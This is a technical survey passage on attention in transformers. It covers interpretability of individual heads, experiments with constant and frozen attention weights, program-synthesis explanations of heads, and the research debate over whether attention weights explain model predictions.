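The first example is an induction head that works on rhyme. In one poem it attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" has not appeared before. QK attribution traced this attention to a match between a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then copies the line break, as in ordinary induction, but the matching is looser because it compares sounds instead of words.

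The next head, in an early layer, had three unrelated jobs. Earlier research had studied how it helps measure line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. It also connects the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the pieces of years, such as "1" and "776", which is how Haiku's tokenizer splits 1776. The queries, keys and outputs for the three jobs formed separate clusters, so the head likely treats the jobs differently.

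Both the examples and the QK attributions suggested that the head handled every year from 1000 to 1999, all of which the tokenizer splits in the same way. But when Luger and colleagues tried each year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. They give no reason for the cutoff. Their explanation of the weight in one sentence was accurate, but it did not give them a rule that held for other sentences.

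Luger and colleagues also returned to one of the heads that select multiple-choice answers. None of the texts that activated it most strongly contained a multiple-choice question. The head seemed to copy, more generally, whatever content the model had marked as relevant, for instance in a dialogue or in a function that classifies sentiment. Each setting involved different features, which were nearly unrelated in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix mapped them close together. They think the head probably performs one general operation, but they have no description of it precise enough to test against every example.

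The last head attends to the item that doesn't belong. In a sentence about Madrid, it attended to Messi, who did not play for Real Madrid, instead of Modrić, who did. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences, each stating that five cities are in a particular country when one of them is not. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more strongly from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

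The QK circuit explains this preference. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities had a mean cosine similarity of +0.17, on a scale from −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions to 1 for vectors that point the same way. After the head applies its query and key matrices, the mean was −0.47 for the country's own cities and +0.01 for cities elsewhere. The foreign city therefore gets more attention because the head lowers the scores of the country's own cities, not because the foreign city matches the country especially well. To understand the weight in this case, one has to look at the competing scores.

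On ordinary text, the pattern was much less clear. In one passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. Ivory Coast was the only other country in the passage. In the QK attribution, the strongest pair was an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambia feature at "a". An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and written Zambia features at "a".

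When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With "Lusaka", the Zambian capital, it was 0.10. The median for the other 51 African countries they tried was 0.27, so being a different country raised the weight but does not explain all of the original 0.87. The swaps changed the query and left "a" as it was, so the evidence that the Zambia features at "a" mattered comes from the attribution and from tracing the earlier head, not from removing those features. Still, the case clearly shows how a heatmap over words can mislead, because the weight on "a" depended mostly on what an earlier head had stored there rather than on the word itself.

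### Obstacles to reading whole models this way

Luger and colleagues list four obstacles to extending this work from selected heads to whole attention layers. The most basic is that nobody knows what the natural units of attention look like. Researchers study heads because the architecture provides them, but a head may contain several units or only part of one. Researchers have also mostly looked at one pair of positions at a time. A head could implement a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" just by giving A higher scores, and looking at any single pair would not reveal the rule.

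The second obstacle is that a head can do unrelated things, as the head with three jobs does. A single neuron writes in only one direction, so later layers need other neurons to tell its different meanings apart. A head can write in many directions, so it can keep several jobs separate on its own. Luger and colleagues would like someone to split such a head into three, each with one job, and check that the three together reproduce the original. Nobody had done this when they wrote.

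The third obstacle is that one job may be spread over several heads. Luger and colleagues suspected this happens but knew of no confirmed example in a real large language model. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found something close to it in a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They split its weight matrices into small pieces, trained so that only a few are needed for any input. One piece of the query matrix and one piece of the key matrix, both spanning several heads, together produced attention to recent tokens. Removing the pair's contribution to the scores eliminated this attention in every head that had shown a substantial amount of it.

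The same query piece, paired with a different key piece, directed attention to punctuation and line breaks. Each head's weights thus combined several behaviours, each of which was spread over several heads. But attending to the previous token was already visible in one head, which gave that token about 60% of its attention. Luger and colleagues were asking for a behaviour that is hard to recognise in any single head and becomes clear only when one looks at several together.

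Their fourth obstacle is that a head compares queries and keys along many dimensions at once, and its output can also vary along many dimensions. This would remain a problem even if researchers found the right units. Several existing methods simplify it by learning units that each write in a single direction, but they split a behaviour such as induction into many units, one for each kind of content it copies. Some behaviours may need nearly all of a head's dimensions. This could be true of the head that copies relevant content, and Luger and colleagues say they are "nowhere near a complete description of it".

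## Does the gate need to depend on the input, and what is still set by hand?

An induction head must change its attention weights with every input, because the token it copies can be anywhere in the text. Other heads use almost the same weights for every input. A previous-token head, for example, always attends one position back, so training could have fixed its attention weights. If most heads were like this, input-dependent gating would matter much less than the comparison with hand-set selection suggests. Researchers have tested this by holding the attention weights constant and measuring how much worse the model gets.

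### Replacing the weights with their average

Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, tested BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, three transformer encoders, in two sizes each. For every head $h$, they ran the model on a collection of texts $D$ and averaged the grids of attention weights:

$$C^h = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i=1}^{|D|} A^h_i$$

Here $A^h_i$ is the head's grid for text $i$. They then used $C^h$ on every input, so the fifth token gave the fourth the same weight in every text, whatever the two words were. This is learned fixed selection applied to positions. Information still passes between words, but always in the same proportions.

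They left the rest of the model unchanged and trained a small classifier on its internal vectors for each of six tasks. Scores were on average 8% lower than for the same models with ordinary attention. The table gives the results for the smaller RoBERTa, including a run with every head's output set to zero.

| Task | Ordinary attention | Constant weights | Heads zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
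| Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Is a film review positive? | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Which words are names? | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| What part of speech is each word? | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

The last column makes the 8% harder to interpret. Some of these tasks barely need attention, so a model can score well without it. Attention raised the score for finding names by 0.35, and constant weights kept about nine tenths of that gain. They kept only about a quarter of the gain for judging whether one sentence follows from another. That judgement requires comparing words across two sentences, and the words that matter differ from pair to pair.

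Constant weights did well partly because many heads attend in simple patterns. In about 90% of the averaged grids, tokens attended mostly to themselves or their neighbours. About 40% of the grids put most of their weight on the marker tokens that these models add to every text. A constant grid can put its weight on a marker only if the marker is always in the same place, so Hassid and colleagues moved the end marker to a fixed position in every input. They therefore made a little of the selection by hand.

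They also looked for the heads that could most easily do without computed weights. For each head, they trained a number that blended its computed grid with its constant one, then used only the constant grid in the heads that relied least on the computed one. Doing this to half the heads usually reduced performance very little, and a few models even improved. When all the heads were made constant, the better models lost more performance. Six models are too few to establish a trend, but this result is a reason not to assume that today's much stronger models would lose as little.

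The damage was greater on the task these models were originally trained on, filling in hidden words. Performance on this task is measured by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The logarithm of perplexity rose by 1 to 1.5 in the smaller models, so perplexity itself grew about three- to fourfold. Hassid and colleagues suspect that the models were too specialised in this task to adapt to the change. They cite as evidence ELECTRA, which was trained on a different task and whose log perplexity rose by only 0.44. But ELECTRA was much worse at filling in words from the start, so it had less room to get worse. This leaves open the simpler explanation that predicting words needs input-dependent attention.

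### Training with frozen attention

A model trained with input-dependent attention may rely on it more than it needs to. If the attention weights are instead fixed before training, the rest of the network learns to work with them. Raganato and colleagues (2020) did this for most of the encoder patterns in a translation model. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (Dong, Noci and colleagues, 2025) compares an ordinary transformer with two restricted versions.

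Frozen-QK keeps its query and key matrices at their random starting values, but its attention weights still depend on the input because the model multiplies those matrices by the token vectors. Training can also change these vectors so that comparing them through the random matrices gives useful results. Only MixiT can be used to test what happens without input-dependent gating, because its attention weights are themselves fixed random numbers, the same for every input of a given length.

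| Task | Standard | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Checking whether brackets balance | 95.8% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Judging whether a review is positive | 90.6% | 90.9% | 92.6% |
| Looking up a value by its key | 100% | 97.0% | 11.2% |
| Repeated lookup | 99.99% | 96.7% | 48.6% |

In the lookup task, the model reads up to 30 key-value pairs, then one of the keys again, and must produce that key's value. The right pair can be anywhere in the list, but MixiT gives each position a fixed weight regardless of which key is repeated. The repeated lookup task chains several lookups. In the sequence "adcada", the model starts from the final "a", finds that "d" followed the previous "a", and then finds that "c" followed the previous "d", so the answer after two steps is "c".

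MixiT did slightly better than the standard model on reviews. Dong and colleagues conclude that sentiment depends largely on the combined set of words in a review. A review like "The trailer looked boring, but the film is great" does need the weights to shift, but such reviews must be too rare in this dataset to affect the overall result much. If a constant mixture classifies reviews equally well, a model's success at the task is no evidence that its changing weights were useful, which matters to anyone who wants to use attention to explain classifiers.

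On Wikipedia articles, the standard model's perplexity was about 16, Frozen-QK's was 22 and MixiT's was about 42. On educational web pages, the figures were about 21, 24 and 59. Dong and colleagues call Frozen-QK's results competitive, although its perplexity on Wikipedia articles is about a third higher than the standard model's. MixiT's attention weights are random as well as fixed, so its results don't show how well a language model could do with fixed weights learned in training.

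Frozen-QK solved the lookup task by forming an induction head. Dong and colleagues take this to show that models don't need trainable attention weights to form such circuits. That description is a little misleading, because the frozen parts were the two matrices that compare the vectors, and training still changed the attention weights by changing the vectors themselves. Dong and colleagues also prove that one Frozen-QK layer, with enough heads and a feed-forward network, can approximate any continuous function that respects the order of the tokens. The proof does not extend to MixiT, because its attention layer can only add up token vectors in fixed proportions.

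In a separate experiment, the models were trained to memorise 262,144 random pairs, more than the restricted versions could hold. The standard model learned all of them, Frozen-QK 69% and MixiT 67%. A fourth version, with ordinary attention but frozen feed-forward layers, learned 19%. Trainable queries and keys therefore helped memorisation more than their small share of the parameters would suggest. Making the attention weights depend on the input made little difference, since Frozen-QK and MixiT did almost equally well.

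### A proof about selecting tokens

These experiments compare particular models, and a cleverer network without attention might still have managed the lookups. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot*, address this with a task simple enough to analyse exactly. The input is a list of $T$ tokens, each made of $d$ random numbers, together with a list $y$ of $q$ positions. The network must return the average of the tokens at those positions:

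$$\text{target} = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{j=1}^{q} x_{y_j}$$

If an input has 200 tokens and lists positions 4, 90 and 151, the answer is the average of the tokens at those positions. The next input may list three other positions.

They prove that gradient descent, starting from zero, trains a one-layer transformer to solve this with as little error as one likes. The simplest version of the proof gives each position its own separate code. The attention layer then learns to compare position codes and to ignore the tokens' contents, and a single number $C$ measures how strongly it does so. Each of the $q$ correct positions gets the weight

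$$a = \frac{1}{q + (T-q)\,e^{-C}}$$

With $T = 200$ and $q = 3$, the weight is 0.005 when $C$ is 0, the same as for every other position. It is 0.23 when $C$ is 5 and 0.332 when $C$ is 10, close to the ideal of one third.

A fully connected network takes in all $Td$ numbers as one long list and multiplies them by fixed trained weights. If its first layer has fewer than $Td$ neurons, then at least one way of changing the input has no effect on that layer, and so none on anything after it. The correct answer does change, so the network must make errors. Wang, Wei and colleagues prove that, whatever its depth and activation function,

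$$\text{expected squared error} \;\ge\; \frac{T-q}{T\,q\,(T-1)}$$

The "cannot" in the title is stronger than this result. It applies only to networks with a narrow first layer, and the guaranteed error is small. In their own experiment, with 200 tokens of five numbers each and three positions to select, the bound is about 0.0017, while the average squared size of the correct answer is about 1.67. The theorem thus rules out errors below about 0.1% for first layers of up to 999 neurons, and it says nothing against wider ones. The more important difference is in how the width grows. The fully connected network needs a width proportional to the number of tokens, while the transformer needs one that grows only with its logarithm. (The transformer still has to store a vector for every token, so this is a saving in width rather than in total work.)

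The task also makes selection unusually easy because the input lists the relevant positions. Its designers encode this list as a query vector whose dot product is 1 with the code of each listed position and close to 0 with every other code. The proof shows that attention is an efficient way to carry out a selection that changes with each input, but the model only has to learn to use these dot products, not discover which tokens are relevant.

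### Attention rules written as programs

Weights that depend on the input may still follow a simple rule. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had a language model write a short Python program for each attention head in four transformers. It saw a summary of the head's strongest weights on simple stories and wrote a function that takes a text and returns a grid of weights. They scored each program by its overlap with the real grid:

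$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})}$$

If a head gives three positions weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the program puts all the weight on the first, the overlap is 0.67 / 1.33, or about 50%.

The program that best fitted a head was often written for a different one, so Hayes and colleagues chose each head's program from the whole library. The average overlap was 69% for GPT-2 Small, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B. The library had 1,664 programs, one per head, but Hayes and colleagues report that fewer than 1,000 can reproduce the patterns in these three models. BERT was harder to fit, perhaps because its tokens can attend in both directions.

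They then ran the models with programs in place of some heads' computed weights, starting with the heads the programs fitted best. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average. But when heads received programs from the wrong category, perplexity rose by more than 1,000% before a tenth of the heads had been replaced.

Setting the heads' output to zero was a more demanding comparison. Zeroing did more harm than substituting programs in GPT-2 Small and Llama-3B at every level tested, but in TinyLlama the two were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads were affected. Hayes and colleagues think the first heads they replaced were mostly attention sinks, which contribute little. The same problem affects their results on six question-answering benchmarks. Models kept nearly all their accuracy with 30–40% of heads replaced, but GPT-2 Small did about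 as well with up to half its heads removed.

A successful replacement shows that someone can write down the rule for the weights without using the model's queries and keys. It does not show that a constant gate would have been enough, because the programs take the text as input. For some heads, the rule is almost constant. In the early layers of GPT-2 Small, most of the best-fitting programs attend mainly to the first token. Others, more common in the middle layers, follow the grammar of the sentence, so their weights must change with the sentence.

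### The choices that remain

Attention removes some human decisions, but under Kriuk's accounting rule, the decisions it adds or leaves in place also count. A transformer's designers still make the following decisions before it processes any input.

| Choice | What it determines |
|---|---|
| Numbers of layers and heads | How many sets of weights the model computes for each input |
| Size of the queries and keys | How detailed a comparison each head can make |
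| Mask | Which positions a token may never attend to |
| Window and maximum length | How far attention can reach, and where the input stops |
| Position encoding | How the model represents order and distance |
| Token or patch size | What counts as one item to be weighted |
| Number of tokens to keep | How much of the input later layers process |

The choice of position encoding, which is set by hand, can affect whether a transformer works on longer inputs than it was trained on. Wang, Wei and colleagues trained their transformer on lists of 200 tokens and tested it on lists of 250 to 400. With the same attention mechanism, the error on the longer lists fell towards zero when they redrew the position codes during training, but never did when they kept the codes fixed.

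Some researchers have tried to automate the choices at the bottom of the table. *Dynamic Granularity Matters* (2025) describes a vision transformer that sets its patch and window sizes separately for each image, using finer ones where the image is more complex. It judges complexity by edge density, entropy and frequency content, three measures that the designers still chose. *EviViT* (2026) describes a model that predicts where in a picture the evidence for a question lies and rereads those regions in full detail. It learned where to look from records of people searching images. Adding it to two existing models made their answers more accurate and reduced the average number of tokens they used. The researchers tested a range of token budgets, so the budget was still set by hand.

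Kriuk makes a bolder claim about PCT-ViT, a vision transformer that Gao and colleagues published in 2025. He says that it concentrates on the most informative tokens without exposing any window-length, threshold or token-pruning settings "to the operator". He does not list what its designers fixed, although his own rule counts those choices too. Elsewhere in the book, he notes that methods for pruning a network add two settings, a rate and a criterion. A method for pruning tokens must also determine both somehow. His claim may be true of what the user sees, but it does not establish that PCT-ViT involves fewer human choices in total.

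Kriuk also estimates that a typical applied project involves at least fifty such decisions, and sometimes several hundred. Most of them, such as the learning rate and the batch size, have nothing to do with attention. Even if attention fully replaced manual feature selection, people would still have to do most of the tuning.

### A gate that does better with hand-chosen features

Putting human choices back sometimes helps. In *Recommending Bacterial Cultivation Conditions from 16S rRNA*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how to grow a bacterium from one of its genetic sequences, about 1,500 letters long. Biologists know that nine regions of this sequence vary a lot between species and the rest is nearly the same in all of them. A prediction counts as correct only if the growth medium, temperature, acidity and oxygen needs are all correct.

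Their model multiplies the vector at each position by a gate before passing it to a six-layer transformer:

$$g_i = \sigma(W f_i + b)$$

The list $f_i$ has four entries: whether position $i$ is in a variable region, how far along the sequence it is, the share of G and C in the surrounding 21 letters, and how varied those letters are. Training sets $W$ and $b$, but people chose the four features and the 21-letter window.

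| Gate | All four conditions correct |
|---|---|
| None | 36.8% |
| Learned from position alone | 38.6% |
| All four features | 41.5% |
| All except the variable-region label | 38.2% |

The transformer without a gate had eight attention heads in every layer and could in principle have learned to favour the variable regions, but giving the model their locations still improved the result by several points. The gate that scored 38.6% used no biological features and took its values from a trained table with 32 position bins. Those values were the same for every sequence, whatever its letters, so the selection was learned but fixed.

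The full gate responds to the sequence, but most of the further gain, from 38.6% to 41.5%, comes from the region label, which the researchers obtained by aligning each sequence to a reference annotated by experts. The two measures computed directly from nearby letters added only 0.7 and 0.5 points, less than the variation between training runs. The comparison doesn't include a gate that learns its own features from the sequence, so it can't separate the benefit of responding to the input from the benefit of the biologists' knowledge.

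The hand-chosen features helped most when data were scarce. With 5% of the training data, the gated model got 26.7% right and the ungated one 18.3%, a gap of 8.4 points that shrank to 4.7 with all the data. More data might narrow it further. But adding the gate to RNABERT, a model pretrained on RNA sequences, still raised its score from 39.7% to 44.2%.

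## Does a different set of weights with the same output refute the explanation?

A model sometimes performs as well with constant or random attention weights as with computed ones, so very different weights can lead to the same output. For example, suppose three positions have values 2, 1 and 3. The weights (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0.5) both give an output of 2. A reader would credit position 1 alone from a heatmap of the first set, but only positions 2 and 3 from a heatmap of the second.

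Many more sets of weights give the same output, because the weights have to meet only two conditions:

$$a_1+a_2+a_3=1, \qquad 2a_1+a_2+3a_3=2$$

Any set that gives positions 2 and 3 equal weight meets both. A classifier with one attention layer has the same freedom on a much larger scale. Its final layer multiplies the averaged vector by trained coefficients $w$ to get a score, so each hidden state $h_j$ affects the prediction only through one number, $w \cdot h_j$:

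$$\text{score} = b + \sum_j a_j\,(w\cdot h_j)$$

In IMDB, a standard dataset of film reviews, the average review has 179 words. That makes 179 weights, and still only two conditions.

Whether a different set of weights with the same output refutes attention as explanation depends on what someone claims about the weights. The claim may be that no other weights could have produced the output, that the weights faithfully describe how this model produced it, or that an outsider can use them to audit a model, for instance for reliance on gender. Evidence against one of these claims does not necessarily refute the others.

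### Weak correlations and alternative weights

Jain and Wallace reasoned that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and that changing the weights should change the prediction. They tested models on film reviews, news, hospital records and tweets about drug side effects, and on answering questions and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Most of the models used a bidirectional LSTM as the encoder.

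To test agreement, they ranked the words of each text by attention weight and by gradient, and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ. τ is the share of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The table also gives results for leave-one-out and for the simpler encoder, which computes each hidden state from its own word.

| Texts | Gradient, recurrent encoder | Gradient, simple encoder | Leave-one-out, recurrent encoder |
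|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (negative) | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Newsgroup posts (baseball) | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Hospital records (diabetes) | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Puzzles that need two facts | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |

A τ of 0.37 means the rankings put about two in three pairs of words in the same order, and 0.65 means about five in six. Jain and Wallace suspect the difference arises because the recurrent encoder mixes words together.

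Part of the simple encoder's advantage comes from measuring gradients with the attention weights held fixed. In that encoder, the gradient for a word then equals its attention weight times another factor, so some correlation is built in. But leave-one-out, which does not hold the weights fixed, also agreed much better with attention in the simple encoder, by about 0.375 on average.

Long texts contain many irrelevant words whose importance ranking is mostly noise, which could lower τ. Jain and Wallace reply that the same noise should weaken the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, yet that agreement was on average more than 0.2 higher than attention's agreement with either measure. They leave open the possibility that attention identifies the few most important words correctly and misorders only the rest. The correlations are evidence against faithfulness, but mainly against treating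 the weight on a recurrent hidden state as a weight on the word at that position.

For their other requirement, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed and shuffled the attention weights among them 100 times per text. In many texts the prediction barely moved, even when one word had originally received most of the weight. They then searched directly for weights as different as possible from the originals. In simplified form, the search was

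$$\text{maximise } \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde a, a) \quad\text{subject to}\quad |\hat y(\tilde a) - \hat y(a)| \le 0.01$$

where $a$ are the original weights, $\tilde a$ the alternative ones and $\hat y$ the predicted probability. JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights that share no position, such as (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0.5). For question answering, with its many possible answers, they raised the limit to 0.05.

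The search often found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to the maximum of 0.69. In one negative review, the model weighted "waste" heavily and gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. Alternative weights that emphasised "was" gave the same probability. Such alternatives were only slightly harder to find when the original weights were concentrated on a few words. The main exception was hospital records of patients with diabetes, where changing the weights changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace think a few words in those records are such strong evidence that the model needs them.

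When a model is confident, the alternative weights can also stay within the limit of 0.01 without reproducing the original score. For example, a probability of 0.998 corresponds to a score of about 6.2, but any score above about 4.4 keeps the probability within the limit.

These results refute the claim of uniqueness, at least for this kind of classifier, but they are much weaker evidence about faithfulness. If a model computed the weights (1, 0, 0) in the opening example, its output came from position 1, even though positions 2 and 3 could have supplied the same number. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that the model's own attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the alternative weights, and that a prediction may have several good explanations. They maintain that a model should highlight all of them in that case. But an incomplete explanation can still be true, as with the tissue slides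 that had two sufficient sets of patches.

### Four tests in reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation results convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights, because it treats the weights as numbers that can be set independently of the rest of the model. In a trained model, a network trained together with the other layers computes the weights. Jain and Wallace bypassed that network and ran a separate search for each text, so they never produced a model that would assign the alternative weights itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests that keep more of the model in place and ran them on the classification tasks.

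Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks needed attention at all. They trained models with equal weights on every word and compared F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms. On AG News, where the task is to tell business from world news, F1 was 0.960 with equal weights and 0.964 with learned ones. On diabetes records the figures were 0.706 and 0.775, and on film reviews 0.879 and 0.902. They dropped AG News and the newsgroup posts from further tests, since "attention is not explanation if you don't need it." The low correlation of 0.08 in the table above comes from those newsgroup posts, so it describes a model whose learned attention weights did little to improve its predictions.

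Wiegreffe and Pinter also measured how much the weights vary by chance, by training eight models that differed only in their random starting values. On SST, a dataset of single sentences from film reviews, the models weighted the words similarly. On records of patients without diabetes, the weights varied widely between models, so it is less surprising that a search could find very different weights for those records. Such a record may contain no particular word that shows the absence of diabetes, so a model could put its weight almost anywhere.

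The most demanding test was to train a whole model as an adversary. For each text, its training loss was

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_{\text{new}}, \hat y_{\text{old}}) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(a_{\text{new}} \,\|\, a_{\text{old}})$$

The first term keeps the new model's predictions close to those of the original model. It is the same measure of changed predictions that Jain and Wallace used for leave-one-out. The second term rewards attention weights that differ from the original ones, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that reward. The new model has to compute its attention weights from the text, using the same parameters for all texts.

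A model can be trained to give nearly the same predictions with different attention weights. On film reviews, one such model's weights diverged from the original weights by 0.405 on average, while its predictions changed by only 0.014 on average and its F1 of 0.906 was as good as the original model's. Jain and Wallace's search had found larger divergences for the same change in predictions, so it exaggerated how freely a real model could vary its weights. How far the trained model's weights could diverge without a large drop in F1 depended on the task. On film reviews, F1 was still 0.905 at a divergence of 0.615, but on diabetes records a divergence of 0.646 lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.690.

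Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that this result should worry anyone who wants attention to give the only true explanation of a decision. It extends the case against a unique explanation from weights changed in isolation to complete models. But the adversary is a different model and may combine its hidden states differently, so each model's weights could describe its own computation.

In the remaining test, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether the weights are useful to another model. They trained a simple classifier that processes each word separately and averages the results using attention weights taken from elsewhere. The table gives the classifier's F1.

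| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Learned by the LSTM model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple classifier did better with the LSTM model's weights than with weights it learned itself, so the LSTM's weights carry information about which words matter for the task. The adversary's weights were much worse on three of the four tasks, the exception being anemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that in that task a few words tend to decide the answer and that the adversary's weights had stayed closer to the original ones. The diabetes comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because the F1 of the adversary that supplied those weights had itself fallen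 to 0.690. The gap between 0.905 and 0.700 on film reviews is better evidence, because the adversary was as accurate as the original model on that task.

The gap is harder to interpret. A recurrent adversary can move information about "dreadful" into the hidden state of a neighbouring word and then attend to that state. Its attention weights would be useless to a classifier that sees one word at a time, but they would correctly show which hidden states the adversary used.

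A later study by Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, supports this reading. They estimated how much information about the model's output is carried by the hidden states at each attention rank. In a bidirectional LSTM with the kind of attention used in Bahdanau's translator, hidden states with larger weights consistently tended to carry more information. This remained true after they trained models adversarially to produce different weights. The pattern disappeared among nearly equal weights, so small differences in weight mean little even for hidden states. For these models, the weights seem to be a reasonable guide to which hidden states are informative, but a poor guide to which words are.

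Researchers still use Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument that attention can be *an* explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) relies on it to justify highlighting sentences in legal cases, though it also checks what happens to the prediction when those sentences are missing. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) says the question is still contested and that researchers had mostly tested it on encoder models for classification.

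### A proof for transformer heads

In the classifiers above, much of the freedom to change the weights without changing the output comes from reducing a vector to a single score. A transformer head outputs a whole vector, which imposes more conditions on the weights. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that different weights can still produce the same output when the text is long.

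Let $v_j$ be the value at position $j$, with $d$ entries, and let $\delta_j$ be a change to its attention weight. The new weights are valid and leave the head's output exactly as it was if

$$\sum_j \delta_j v_j = 0, \qquad \sum_j \delta_j = 0, \qquad a_j+\delta_j \ge 0$$

The first equation gives one condition for each of the $d$ entries in a value vector, and the second adds one more. With $n$ positions there are $n$ unknowns and at most $d+1$ independent conditions, so at least $n-d-1$ independent directions of change remain. In the opening example, $n$ is 3 and $d$ is 1, which leaves one direction, (−1, 0.5, 0.5). Value vectors in BERT's heads have 64 entries, so a text of 128 tokens leaves at least 63 directions.

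The last condition, that no weight may become negative, limits the size of the change. Softmax weights are always above zero, so some change is possible in every direction. But if a head puts nearly all its weight on one position, a substantial change has to take weight from that position, and depending on the value vectors, this may be impossible without changing the output. The proof is therefore weakest for heads with concentrated attention, such as an induction head that has found its match.

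Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the weights that cancels out, and called the rest effective attention. In the opening example, both sets of weights reduce to about (0.29, 0.14, 0.43). These numbers still give an output of 2, but they sum to 0.86, and position 3 has the largest share even if the head put all its weight on position 1. Effective attention is unique, but it doesn't show the weights that the head applied.

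In BERT, effective and ordinary attention are identical for texts of up to 64 tokens and differ more as texts get longer. Heads in the middle layers put large weights on the marker that separates sentences. Effective attention lacks this peak, which fits earlier evidence that attending to the marker has almost no effect. Other papers try to make the weights unique without the side effects of effective attention. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) defines a different correction that keeps the weights non-negative and summing to 1. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) changes the architecture, giving each head value vectors as long as the token vectors, so that the weights stay unique for much longer texts.

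All this concerns what someone could infer from a head's output on one text. The model computes one set of weights from its queries and keys, and anyone with access to the model can read them. Brunner's proof, like the opening example, shows only that different weights can produce the same output. The head does use the weights it computes, since it multiplies its values by them.

Even someone who sees only inputs and outputs can often recover the weights by trying other inputs. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) describes how to do this for a layer with one head whose value matrix has full rank:

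1. Run the layer on one token at a time. A single token gets a weight of 1, so the output reveals its value.
2. Run it on $d+1$ suitably chosen tokens, one of them all zeros. With that many tokens, $n-d-1$ is zero, so only one set of weights fits the output.
3. Take logarithms of the ratios of those weights. This gives the matrix that produces the attention scores.

Once we know the score matrix, we can compute the weights on every other input, including texts too long for Brunner's method to determine them. The weights may therefore be uniquely determined for the model as a whole even when they are ambiguous on one text.

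*Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (Konda, 2026) proves a similar result for attention-only networks of any depth with one head per layer. Apart from exceptional cases, two such networks that compute the same function on all inputs must have the same attention scores. For single layers with several heads, *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) shows that input-output behaviour determines everything but the order of the heads if the heads work on separate parts of the input vectors. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) shows that input-output behaviour can also distinguish heads that don't work on separate parts, if their score matrices differ.

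These theorems support Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection that attention weights cannot be chosen freely for each input. A model needs a different score matrix to produce different weights on one review, and in these simple networks that usually changes its output on some other input. But the feed-forward layers in a real transformer, which these networks lack, might compensate for the change.

Konda also describes exceptions that matter for audits. In one three-layer network with two-token inputs, the second layer makes both tokens identical. Any weights in the third layer then give the same average, so no one can determine that layer's scores from inputs and outputs, or even tell whether they are all zero. Outside the exceptions, the evidence can still be too small to measure. Around an input of zeros, the last layer's scores affect only derivatives of the output of order 3 or higher at depth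 one, and of order 55 or higher at depth four.

### Different models for the same task

Two models can also do a task equally well without computing the same function on all inputs. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied this with bracket languages in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*. A model reads a string such as "( [ ]" and must predict which closing bracket may come next, here ")". A textbook method keeps a stack of the brackets still open. One would expect a transformer using this method to attend to the last unmatched opening bracket.

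Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can solve the task with equal attention to every position the mask allows. For example, the first layer can give each bracket a vector for its type and depth, so that matching brackets cancel in the second layer's average. In "( [ ]", the square brackets cancel and only "(" is left. A feed-forward network can then identify the type of the deepest unclosed bracket. The average gets smaller as the string gets longer, but a normalisation step restores its scale.

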